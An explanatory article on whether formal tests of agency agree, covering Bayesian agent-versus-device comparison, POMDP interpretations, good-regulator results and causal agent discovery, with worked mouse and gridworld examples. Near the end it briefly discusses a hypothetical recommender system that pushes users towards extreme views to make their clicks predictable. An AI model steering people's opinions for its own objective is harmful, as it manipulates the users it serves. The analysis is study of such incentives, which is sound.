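# Do formal tests of agency agree on which physical systems are agents?

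## What is a formal test of agency, and what would an AI use one for?

A formal test of agency is a mathematical procedure for deciding whether, or to what degree, a physical system acts for goals. People make this distinction easily. They say that a mouse runs across the floor because it wants the cheese, and that a stone rolls downhill because of gravity. But the mouse and the stone obey the same physical laws, so the difference between them must lie in something else. Researchers in artificial intelligence, biology, physics and philosophy have tried to define that difference precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition.

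Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, arrange the proposals from strong to weak. The strongest require at least a minimal grade of consciousness, while the weakest count anything that interacts with its surroundings, including a river wearing away its banks. The paper's own account falls between these. It defines an agent as something that organises information about its environment into a model and uses the model in later interactions, so a system of four electrons might qualify. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, use a much stricter definition, in which an agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably take the best one. They also allow that different fields may need different concepts of agency.

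Because there are so many notions of agency, the word "agent" is useful only relative to a test, so an agent here is a system that some named test classifies as acting for goals. The contrasting term, "device", comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). Calling a system a device means describing directly how its outputs follow from its inputs, without mentioning goals.

That contrast comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how a person might predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one works forward from the machine's physical state by the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but be hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one relies on each part doing the job its designer gave it. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works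 out the best move given its goals and information, and expects that move. For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. The choice of stance is pragmatic, so an opponent and a repairman can take different stances towards the same machine without contradicting each other. Orseau and colleagues turned the physical and intentional stances into mathematics and left out the design stance. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while an intentional description can be as short as "it wants to win".

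### The mathematics the tests share

One toy example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate all the definitions. A mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

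A *probability distribution* gives each possible outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. The distribution of the cheese is 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses what to do based on what it observes, such as "always head right". A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes the system supposedly prefers. Here it is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. Together these determine which policy serves the goal better. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a mouse that heads left gets it with probability 0.30.

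The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have if the hypothesis were true. Suppose an observer sees the mouse head right three times running. If the mouse seeks cheese and picks the better direction nine times in ten, that record has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If the mouse moves at random, it has probability 0.5³ = 0.125. *Bayes' rule* turns likelihoods into probabilities for the hypotheses themselves. It weights each likelihood by the hypothesis's prior probability, meaning its probability before the evidence came in, and divides by the total:

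P(H | data) = P(data | H) × P(H) ÷ Σ P(data | H′) × P(H′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis H′ under consideration. With equal priors, the cheese-seeking hypothesis comes out at 0.729 ÷ 0.854, or about 0.85. That figure depends heavily on the competition. Add a third hypothesis, a device that always steps right whatever happens, and the record has probability 1 under it; with three equal priors the cheese-seeking hypothesis falls to 0.39.

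*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all the outcomes. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in *bits* and natural logarithms give it in *nats*, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The position of the cheese has only 0.47 bits, or 0.33 nats, because a guess of "right" is correct nine times in ten. Researchers often report likelihoods on the same scale, as negative logarithms, so a lower score means a better prediction. For the three moves to the right, the cheese-seeking hypothesis scores 0.32 nats and the random one scores 2.08.

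*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. If the mouse sets off left and right equally often, an observer who sees its choice learns 0.19 bits about where it will land, compared with one full bit on a dry floor.

Two quantities are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, learning either one gives you no further information about the other. For example, if an observer knows which square the mouse reached, learning which direction it first chose gives them no further information about the cheese: P(cheese | square, choice) = P(cheese | square). A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables given which the inside of a system is conditionally independent of its outside.

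### What goes in and what comes out

Orseau and colleagues need only the sequence of a system's inputs and outputs, from which they calculate the probability that the system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues need experiments in which someone changes how the world works, for instance by moving the cheese in a way the mouse can learn about, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes in response. From the results, their algorithm produces a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as the utilities those decisions serve.

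The extra work is useful because, Kenton and colleagues argue, a test based only on what a system actually does can mistake coincidence for purpose. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were widened. Other tests start from the full dynamics, the complete rule by which the system and its surroundings change. Researchers rarely have this rule outside simulations.

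A test may return a yes or no, a probability, or a degree of agency, such as a number of bits. Some tests can rule agency out but can't confirm it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a test of this kind. It requires a system to transform the information it receives in a way that nobody could invert, and the transformation itself must be able to adapt over time. A system that doesn't meet both conditions is not an agent under the definitions the paper considers.

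The tests fall into six families.

| Family | Question about the system | Typical input | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison | Does supposing a goal predict its behaviour better than describing a mechanism does? | A record of behaviour | A probability |
| Causal experiments | Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | Results of experiments | Yes or no |
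| Goal-directedness and optimisation | How strongly does it steer towards a given goal? | Behaviour or outcomes, plus a candidate utility function | A degree |
| Markov blankets | Which variables separate its inside from its outside? | Statistics of all the variables | A boundary |
| Self-maintenance | Does it keep itself in existence? | Its dynamics | Yes or no |
| Information measures | How much information passes between its observations, inner states and actions? | Its dynamics or their statistics | A degree |

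### Finding people in a world model

An AI meant to serve people must first identify them in its world model, which is its internal representation of what exists and how it changes. That model may have no entry for "person". It may consist of particles, or of features that a neural network has learned and that have no human-readable names.

Much of the work on value learning, the attempt to have an AI infer what people want and act on it, starts after the agent has been identified. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a system's goal from its behaviour. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) point out in *Artificial Empathy* that the technique typically takes labelled pairs of observations and actions, so someone has already decided which part of the world observes and acts. Without that decision, any physical event could be interpreted as an action taken for a goal, even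 an apple falling off a table.

Oesterheld (2015) states the problem clearly in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economists have formalized it by starting with a set of agents, each with a utility function, but a description of a physical universe doesn't specify which objects are agents or what utility function any object has. Oesterheld illustrates this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state step by step under a fixed rule. The grid and the rule describe that world completely, yet a person looking at a snapshot of it still can't tell what the agents are or what they prefer. Oesterheld's solution considers every possible pattern of cells and weighs how well each utility function would explain it, rather than drawing up a list of agents.

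Even a target much simpler than "person" is hard to locate. The tutorial *ontology identification* considers an AI whose only goal is to make diamond. Diamond has a precise definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers still have to find what represents carbon in the AI's learned model. Even if they find and label it, the AI may later revise its representation for efficiency, and the label will then refer to nothing. The definition also depends on how well the programmers understand physics. A programmer who knew about atoms but not nuclei might write a goal that treats atoms as basic objects, and that goal would no longer match anything in the AI's model once the AI learned that atoms have parts.

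De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this second problem an ontological crisis and tried to repair it. The method searches for a translation between the states of the old and new models that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, then uses that translation to carry the goal over to the new model. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and discovers that there are five. The search found a translation that put the goal at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation to use on large models.

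The tutorial uses chimpanzees to show one way in which people are harder for an AI to identify than diamonds. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can use the word "person" without trouble. But a chimpanzee has some of the relevant parts and abilities and lacks others, and no fact about its brain settles how much an AI should care about it. The AI can't just ask its programmers whenever it is unsure, because it would have to find them in the model too.

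One proposed solution is to have the AI look for agents. Policies, likelihoods and mutual information are not defined in terms of atoms or flesh, so a definition of people as things that pursue goals might still work after a change of physics that made a definition based on what they consist of unusable. Kuhn and colleagues have tried a small version of this in a simulated grid, and Zarncke, in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, has written a program that looks for agents in raw, unlabelled data. But a test of agency can only narrow the search. Kenton and colleagues treat a firm setting its prices as a clear case of an agent, and the mouse is another, so the AI would need some further way to pick out the human beings.

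### Five ways to disagree

Two tests may both classify a woman waiting at a bus stop as an agent but give different results for how much agency she has, where the boundary between her and her surroundings lies, whether the twelve people in the queue are one agent or twelve, and what she wants. An AI trying to help her would need most of these answers, so it is useful to distinguish these kinds of disagreement.

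The tests disagree most plainly about which things are agents. According to Kenton and colleagues, a policy that an AI has learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training is over, because it no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. They consider the training process to be the agent. But Orseau and colleagues give AlphaGo's policy network, which is such a policy, as an example of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance. The tests also disagree about thermostats.

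Two tests can seem to disagree about the degree of agency when they are measuring different quantities. A probability of 0.85 that the mouse is an agent expresses an observer's uncertainty between two descriptions, not how much of an agent the mouse is. With a long enough record, that probability may approach 1 for both a mouse and a human, but Barzegar and colleagues, who grade agents by the complexity of their models, would rank the human far above the mouse.

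In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) illustrate the choice of *boundary* with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They argue that every judgment about agency depends on a frame, which is the set of choices the observer makes before the test about the boundary, the variables and what counts as a goal.

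When there are several candidates at once, the *number* of agents is a separate question from where their boundaries lie. Barzegar and colleagues accept both the ants and the anthill as agents, at different scales. Zarncke's program reported a single agent when given several solar panels that respond to sunlight in exactly the same way.

Observed behaviour may not be enough to identify a system's *goals*. Abel and colleagues recall a standard result about inverse reinforcement learning, that a utility function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Less extreme ambiguities are common. A mouse that always finds its cheese in the right-hand square may want the cheese or the square, and no record of those runs, however long, can show which. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by moving the cheese.

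## Is the system predicted better as a goal-seeker or as a mechanism?

Orseau and colleagues choose between intentional and mechanical descriptions of a system by comparing how well they predict its outputs. An observer predicts each output twice, once as if the system were a device and once as if it were an agent. The observer has to choose beforehand which devices and goals to consider, and that choice strongly affects the result.

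### How the comparison works

"It is a device" predicts nothing until someone says which device. The method therefore uses a *mixture*, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. If d stands for a device and w_d for its prior weight, the device mixture gives a record of behaviour the likelihood

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, d)

and the agent mixture, M_g, is the same kind of sum over agents.

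Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells with walls and four coloured balloons in fixed places. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along paths that the experimenters chose. A device reacts only to the contents of the cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, and a device is a table that lists one move for each. There are about 280 trillion such tables.

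The mixture also includes devices that follow their tables imperfectly, and the whole sum reduces to a simple rule. If a situation has come up n times and the system made a particular move in k of them, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 4) next time. The first prediction for a situation is a guess at 1/4, and predictions improve as the system repeats the same move. For six identical responses to the same situation, the total log loss is 4.43 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing every time.

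For the agent mixture, each candidate goal is to reach one of the four balloons. A planning algorithm works out the best moves towards each balloon from every cell. Inverse reinforcement learning then runs the reasoning backwards and asks for which balloon the recorded moves would have been good ones. Because real agents make mistakes, the method uses *epsilon-greedy* agents, which take a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the mixture averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose the system makes T moves in a row without a mistake, and each cell on the way offers only one best move. The average is then

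∫ (1 − ε)ᵀ dε = 1 ÷ (T + 1)

For 20 moves, that probability is 1/21, which gives a log loss of 3.04 nats, compared with 27.7 nats for random guessing. Not knowing which of the four balloons is the system's goal adds at most 1.39 nats.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of one half, which then cancel out of Bayes' rule:

P(agent | record) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

### What happened in the gridworld

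The scores below are negative log-likelihoods in nats, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 19.47 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 6.85 |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 11.49 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 25.46 |
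| Changes goal on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 34.18 |
| The same path, if agents can't change goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 27.66 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 2.47 |

Exponentiating a gap in nats gives the odds. For the straight run to the balloon, the gap is 6.85 nats, so the odds are e^6.85, or about 944 to 1, in favor of the agent description over the device description. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 944 ÷ 945, or about 0.999.

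The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet its odds are far higher, at about 98,000 to 1, partly because a longer record gives the observer more evidence. An inefficient agent that wanders for long enough can therefore have a higher posterior than an efficient one.

Neither description fits the random walk well, but the formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device. Assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.63, better than either mixture. The formula cannot return "neither" because Orseau and colleagues assume that one of their two mixtures explains any path.

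The paper classifies the wall-follower as a device because "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is such a simple rule, although it grants that an onlooker might be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. The experiment doesn't quite settle this, because the only kind of goal it considered for agents was reaching a balloon, not avoiding walls.

The most revealing case is the triangle that sets off towards one balloon, then turns and heads for another. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, this path looks like very bad planning, and the triangle is easily classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change at step t with probability 1 ÷ (t + 1), so changes become less likely over time. The agent score falls from 92.14 to 30.30 and the triangle is classified as an agent, although the path and the list of devices are unchanged. Changing the assumptions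 about devices can matter just as much. Orseau and colleagues discuss priors over all computable devices, some of which could contain planners.

### The mouse, the rock and the pipe

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that a goal can't compress behaviour whose description is already as short as possible. A single choice between two options takes one bit to write down, so mentioning a goal saves nothing.

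The mouse on the icy floor bears them out. Suppose it sees nothing before it moves. The cheese is usually on the right, so heading right is always its best move, and if it does so T times running the agent mixture gives the record a likelihood of 1 ÷ (T + 1). A mixture of all the devices that go right with some fixed probability gives exactly the same figure. The two stay equal even if the mouse sometimes goes left. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore remains at 0.5, after three moves or three thousand. (The earlier figure of 0.85 came from a contest with random movement alone.)

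The objection is weaker when a single goal covers many situations. Suppose the mouse runs eight different mazes once each and takes the branch with the cheese every time. A device with a separate entry for each maze gives each choice a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood of all eight is 1/256. The likelihood under the cheese-seeking agent is 1/9, and the probability of agency rises to 0.97.

The other objection is that the method might treat the lucky fit of the rock in the pipe as evidence of a purpose. Whether it does depends on the list of devices. Suppose the observer watches the rock under eight strengths of current, with "stay" and "shift" as its two possible outputs. If every device needs a separate entry for each current, the calculation is the same as for the mazes, and the rock is an agent with probability 0.97. Adding the device "never moves" and giving it half of the total weight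 assigned to devices lowers the probability to 0.18.

The rock is a fairly easy case, because a very short mechanical rule describes it completely. A system whose behaviour is complicated and happens to be optimal by luck would be harder, because its device description could not be reduced to a short rule. Such luck becomes rare as the record grows. Twenty independent two-way choices would all come out right by chance about once in a million times. The objection does show that the evidence is limited, because an observer can't tell from a record made in one pipe how anything would behave in a wider one. A system can also be optimal throughout its record for reasons other than luck and still not adapt.

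### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check for consistency instead of comparing predictions. They ask whether a system's internal states could stand for beliefs that change properly with the evidence and lead to the best actions. They assume that the observer already knows how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption.

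Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, had worked out the part about beliefs. An *interpretation map* assigns each internal state of a machine a probability distribution over something hidden in the outside world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule requires.

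One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of signal, heads and tails, and stores only n, the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can read this machine as trying to work out which of two coins is producing the signals, one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands tails two times in three. Every head doubles the odds on the first coin and every tail halves them, so n stands for odds of 2ⁿ to 1. This reading is consistent, but so is one in which each coin favours its side three times in four and n stands for odds of 3ⁿ to 1. Nothing in the machine's workings supports one reading over the other.

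Biehl and Virgo add actions and goals. Their systems are *Moore machines*, in which each input changes an internal state, possibly at random, and the output depends on that state alone. The goals come from *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. These are decision problems in which the decision-maker receives only imperfect signals about the true state of the world and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The theory of POMDPs supplies an optimal policy, π*, that gives the best action for each belief. If ψ(m) is the belief attached to internal state m, and ω(m) is the machine's output in that state, the machine solves the POMDP when its beliefs follow Bayes' rule and

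ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

for every m. Biehl and Virgo call the pair, machine plus POMDP, an agent.

Their worked example, taken from a decision problem with a known solution, is a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1 and receives one of two inputs at each step. It outputs 1 while the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. An observer can read the number as the probability that the hidden world is in the first of its two states. For instance, if the number is 0 and input 1 arrives, the machine changes it to 0.25, which is what Bayes' rule gives in that decision problem.

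The check requires the beliefs to be consistent but doesn't compare them with the machine's real surroundings, so a machine that reasons flawlessly about a world that doesn't exist still passes. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

In another respect the check is very strict, because it accepts only exact Bayesian updating. If the same input can take a machine from one state to either of two others, those two states must carry the same belief. If any state can lead to any other, all states must carry the same belief, so the belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues found that, for machines with finitely many states, non-trivial readings exist only where some transitions are impossible. A tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other would therefore rule out every non-trivial reading, however well the machine normally tracks its surroundings.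 This is a drawback when testing warm, noisy systems such as brains.

### Some goal fits every system

An observer who looks only at outward behaviour has the opposite problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose the observer knows a system's complete policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. The observer then looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a success signal. If the policy makes at least one success as likely as possible there, the observer may attribute to the system the goal of success and the belief that it is in that environment.

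Every policy passes. If success never happens in an environment, all policies do equally badly there, so all of them are optimal.

Requiring a policy to be the only optimal one does not exclude such cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, meets this requirement too. The proof constructs an environment around the policy. At each step, the system succeeds with probability 3/4 if it has so far done exactly what the policy does. After any deviation, no further success is possible. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while any other system runs some risk of deviating before its first success. The policy is therefore uniquely optimal for a system that believes it is in this environment.

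A random policy can't be uniquely optimal in this way unless the system's abilities are limited. Without such limits, its chance of success is the average of those of the policies it mixes, so at least one of them must do as well. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about a driver with no memory who wants to take the second exit from a motorway where all the exits look the same. A driver who continues past each exit with probability p takes the second with probability p × (1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half, so the best memoryless policy is to toss a coin at every exit.

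Even attributions that seem sensible can be odd in some ways. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once but never learns whether it has. Nine times in ten, it succeeds at its first step and enters a situation where only action A would bring another success. Otherwise, it fails and enters a situation that looks the same to it, but where only action B would bring success. The optimal system always chooses B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. Someone who inferred its beliefs from its actions might conclude that it was sure it had failed, even though it had probably succeeded.

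McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues. The result rules out the simple test of counting a system as an agent if it behaves optimally for some goal, because everything passes that test when an observer may attribute any goals and beliefs to the system.

This doesn't rule out the Bayesian comparison, which already assumes that either description can fit any physical system. The comparison tests which description predicts better after weighting, and a goal such as "do exactly what this table specifies" has no advantage by that standard. Writing out a full table for the gridworld takes 48 bits, whether the table is called a mechanism or a goal, while naming one of four balloons takes 2 bits. But the result then depends entirely on the weights. If an observer filled the agent mixture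 with goals copied from the device tables and gave them the same weights, the two mixtures would be identical, and the probability of agency would be 0.5 for every system.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify the better attributions. They suspect the solution will come from bounded rationality, the study of what is optimal for a system with limited memory or computing power.

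### Doorstops and detectives

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Biologists and roboticists have since produced many examples of things that regulate well with no apparent model inside them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a new version of the claim in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). Their version covers these examples, but it allows the models to be trivial.

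They begin with a *good set*, the combined states of controller and environment that an observer counts as satisfactory, such as all those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The controller is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of states R lies wholly inside the good set and, once the pair is in R, it never leaves. For each controller state x, the observer lists the environment states y that occur together with x in R:

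ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

and calls this list the controller's belief. It is a set of possibilities, with no probabilities attached. Because the pair never leaves R, the environment's next state is always on the list for the controller's next state, so the beliefs update consistently. Because R lies inside the good set, the controller always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. The reasoning also works in reverse, so a system is a good regulator exactly when this kind of reading is available.

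A doorstop qualifies, but it has only one internal state, so its belief is always the whole of R, and nothing that happens to the door changes it. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one also qualifies, but the beliefs attributed to the detective change with each clue and reflect what the detective has learned. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, though they don't yet have a measure of this. For a related case, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) precisely defines a model as trivial if the full system splits into the model and an uncoupled remainder, so that knowing the state of one reveals nothing about the other.

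According to Virgo and colleagues, an observer must first choose the system's boundary, what the system is trying to do and how it is supposed to do it. They suggest that the observer could score these choices numerically, so that some interpretations come out better than others. The posterior of Orseau and colleagues is one such score for goals, once the boundary is fixed. A doorstop would score badly as a goal-seeker as long as the list of devices included "stays where it is", since that rule is very short and predicts everything a doorstop does.

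## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

If a mouse always heads right, where the cheese is, records of its behavior can't settle whether it is seeking the cheese. An experimenter can find out by moving the cheese and giving the mouse a chance to notice. Kenton and colleagues base their definition on such experiments: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

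### The mouse and its mechanisms

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The direction the mouse chooses (D) affects the square it lands on (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. For example, an experimenter who lifts the mouse onto the left-hand square intervenes on X.

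Kenton and colleagues then give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the state of the ice, summarised by the probability p that the mouse lands on the side it chose. The mechanism of U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. A graph that includes the mechanisms and any arrows between them is a *mechanised causal graph*.

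Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, introduced graphs like this to separate changes that players can adapt to from changes that come too late for them to adapt. Once the mouse has settled into heading right, it will still head right if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left for a single run without warning. But it can learn to head left if the experimenter puts the cheese there in nine runs out of ten from now on, and only this lasting change is an intervention on a mechanism.

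Mechanisms in nature usually don't respond to one another. Kenton and colleagues give the example of altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that links altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. The mouse's policy is different, because the best direction depends on both the ice and the cheese. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and a mouse that heads left gets it with the remaining probability. The advantage of heading right is therefore

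(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

which is negative when heading left is better.

| Lands on chosen side (p) | Cheese on right (q) | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

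The best direction changes only if p or q crosses one half. If q is reduced from 0.9 to 0.6, the mouse gets less cheese but has no reason to turn round, so an experimenter who tried no larger change might mistake the mouse for a device.

The policy responds to the ice and the cheese, so the graph has an arrow from each to the policy. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese *terminal*, which roughly means that the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake. An arrow must pass two checks to count as terminal.

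The first check is whether the policy still responds to a variable's mechanism after the experimenter stops that variable from affecting anything else. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the arrow from the cheese passes. For the ice, the experimenter has to stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to feed it. A mouse that knows about the coin has no reason to care where it ends up on the ice, so it stops adapting to the ice, and the arrow from the ice is not terminal.

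The other check is whether the system stops responding when its action has no effect. If the experimenter always carries the mouse to the right-hand square, whichever way it set off, the mouse has no reason to adapt its direction to the cheese, so the arrow from the cheese passes this check too.

These checks can distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that wants the right-hand square. A mouse that wants the square would keep adapting to the ice even if a coin toss decided whether it was fed, because it would still need to know which way to set off to reach the square.

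An arrow leads from the cheese to the policy, even though the mouse chooses a direction before it finds any cheese, because the influence runs through earlier rounds. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with a program that repeatedly plays one of several slot machines. The payout rates affect what the program wins in the first round, and those winnings affect its policy in the second. If the diagram leaves out the first round's winnings and merges the two rounds, it has a direct arrow from the payout rates to the policy.

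### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues give one algorithm for finding the arrows and another for finding the agents. To find the arrows, an experimenter takes each pair of variables, including mechanisms, fixes all the others, and tests whether changing one of the pair changes the distribution of the other. If it does for at least one setting of the fixed variables, the algorithm draws an arrow. Fixing the other variables ensures that the arrow represents direct influence, not influence through a third variable. The algorithm then applies the two checks to every arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal ones.

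This test takes many experiments. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. The other four variables are held fixed while each pair is tested, and even if each variable had only two settings, those four could take 16 combinations. That makes up to 480 comparisons before any checks for terminal arrows. Measuring a policy is also slow, because the experimenter has to watch many runs after the mouse has finished learning.

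To find the agents, the algorithm then marks a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. In the mouse's case, D is a decision, U is the utility it serves, and X is neither. In a plain chain of three events, each causing the next, no mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithm finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram if five assumptions hold:

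1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each. A decision is connected to a utility if it affects that utility by some path that doesn't pass through another of the same agent's utilities.
2. Agents maximise their expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. Agents break ties between equally good policies by a fixed order of preference, so they never switch policy for no reason.
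4. Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the journal version, limits the claim to a given set of variables and "certain assumptions". The theorem guarantees that the algorithms will find the decisions and utilities in a system that already contains them. It doesn't show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent, because the fourth assumption rules out the alternatives.

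The second assumption doesn't hold for real mice and people, who learn slowly and make mistakes. The algorithms can still find the decisions that mice and people make under three weaker conditions: the graph must include the goal or something that leads to it, the goal must matter enough to shape the policy, and the experimenter must be able to change which policy is best in a way the system can respond to. But under these conditions, the algorithms may also label things as decisions when they aren't.

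If the first assumption fails, the algorithms can miss an agent. In one of the paper's examples, Red's payoff depends on Blue's choice, and Red's choice affects Blue's payoff but has no path to Red's own. The algorithms treat Red's choice as a chance variable, not a decision.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original paper, raises the more basic objection that the definition never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can be represented by two graphs with essentially the same causal structure, one with some variables labelled as mechanisms and one with no such labels. The algorithms find an agent only in the labelled graph. The paper also describes the procedure as theoretical, not something that researchers can apply in practice.

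Repeated runs can partly settle which variables to label as mechanisms. Something is a mechanism if it stays the same across runs or changes only through learning; otherwise it is an ordinary variable. This distinction works well for a mouse in a maze but is less clear for people, who may change their policy after a single event and who face some decisions only once.

Even when nobody can run the experiments, imagining them can expose mistakes. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content and might push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of those colleagues, had earlier helped propose a safeguard, which was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real clicks. The diagram in that proposal seemed to show that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's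 opinions. But suppose the designers fit the user model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this adaptation as a sign that the system's influence on people is goal-directed.

### Is a frozen policy an agent?

Suppose a computer program takes the mouse's place. It learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, until it always heads right. The programmers then freeze it so it can't learn any more. If someone moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, the program still heads right, and its chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Its policy hasn't adapted, so the program is not an agent by this definition.

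If someone had moved the cheese before training, the program would have learned to head left. Taken together, the training process and the policy it produces do adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent. They treat a thermostat the same way, because its designers would have built it differently for a heater that cooled the room. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from their *creation process*, the design, training or evolution that produced them.

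*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar idea when it defines an agent as a map that gives a policy for each probability distribution the environment might have. The frozen program corresponds to a map that gives "head right" for every distribution. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes between executing a policy that a developer fixed in advance and generating one while running. It treats the difference as a continuum that runs from fixed procedures, through planners, to systems that work out their own courses of action.

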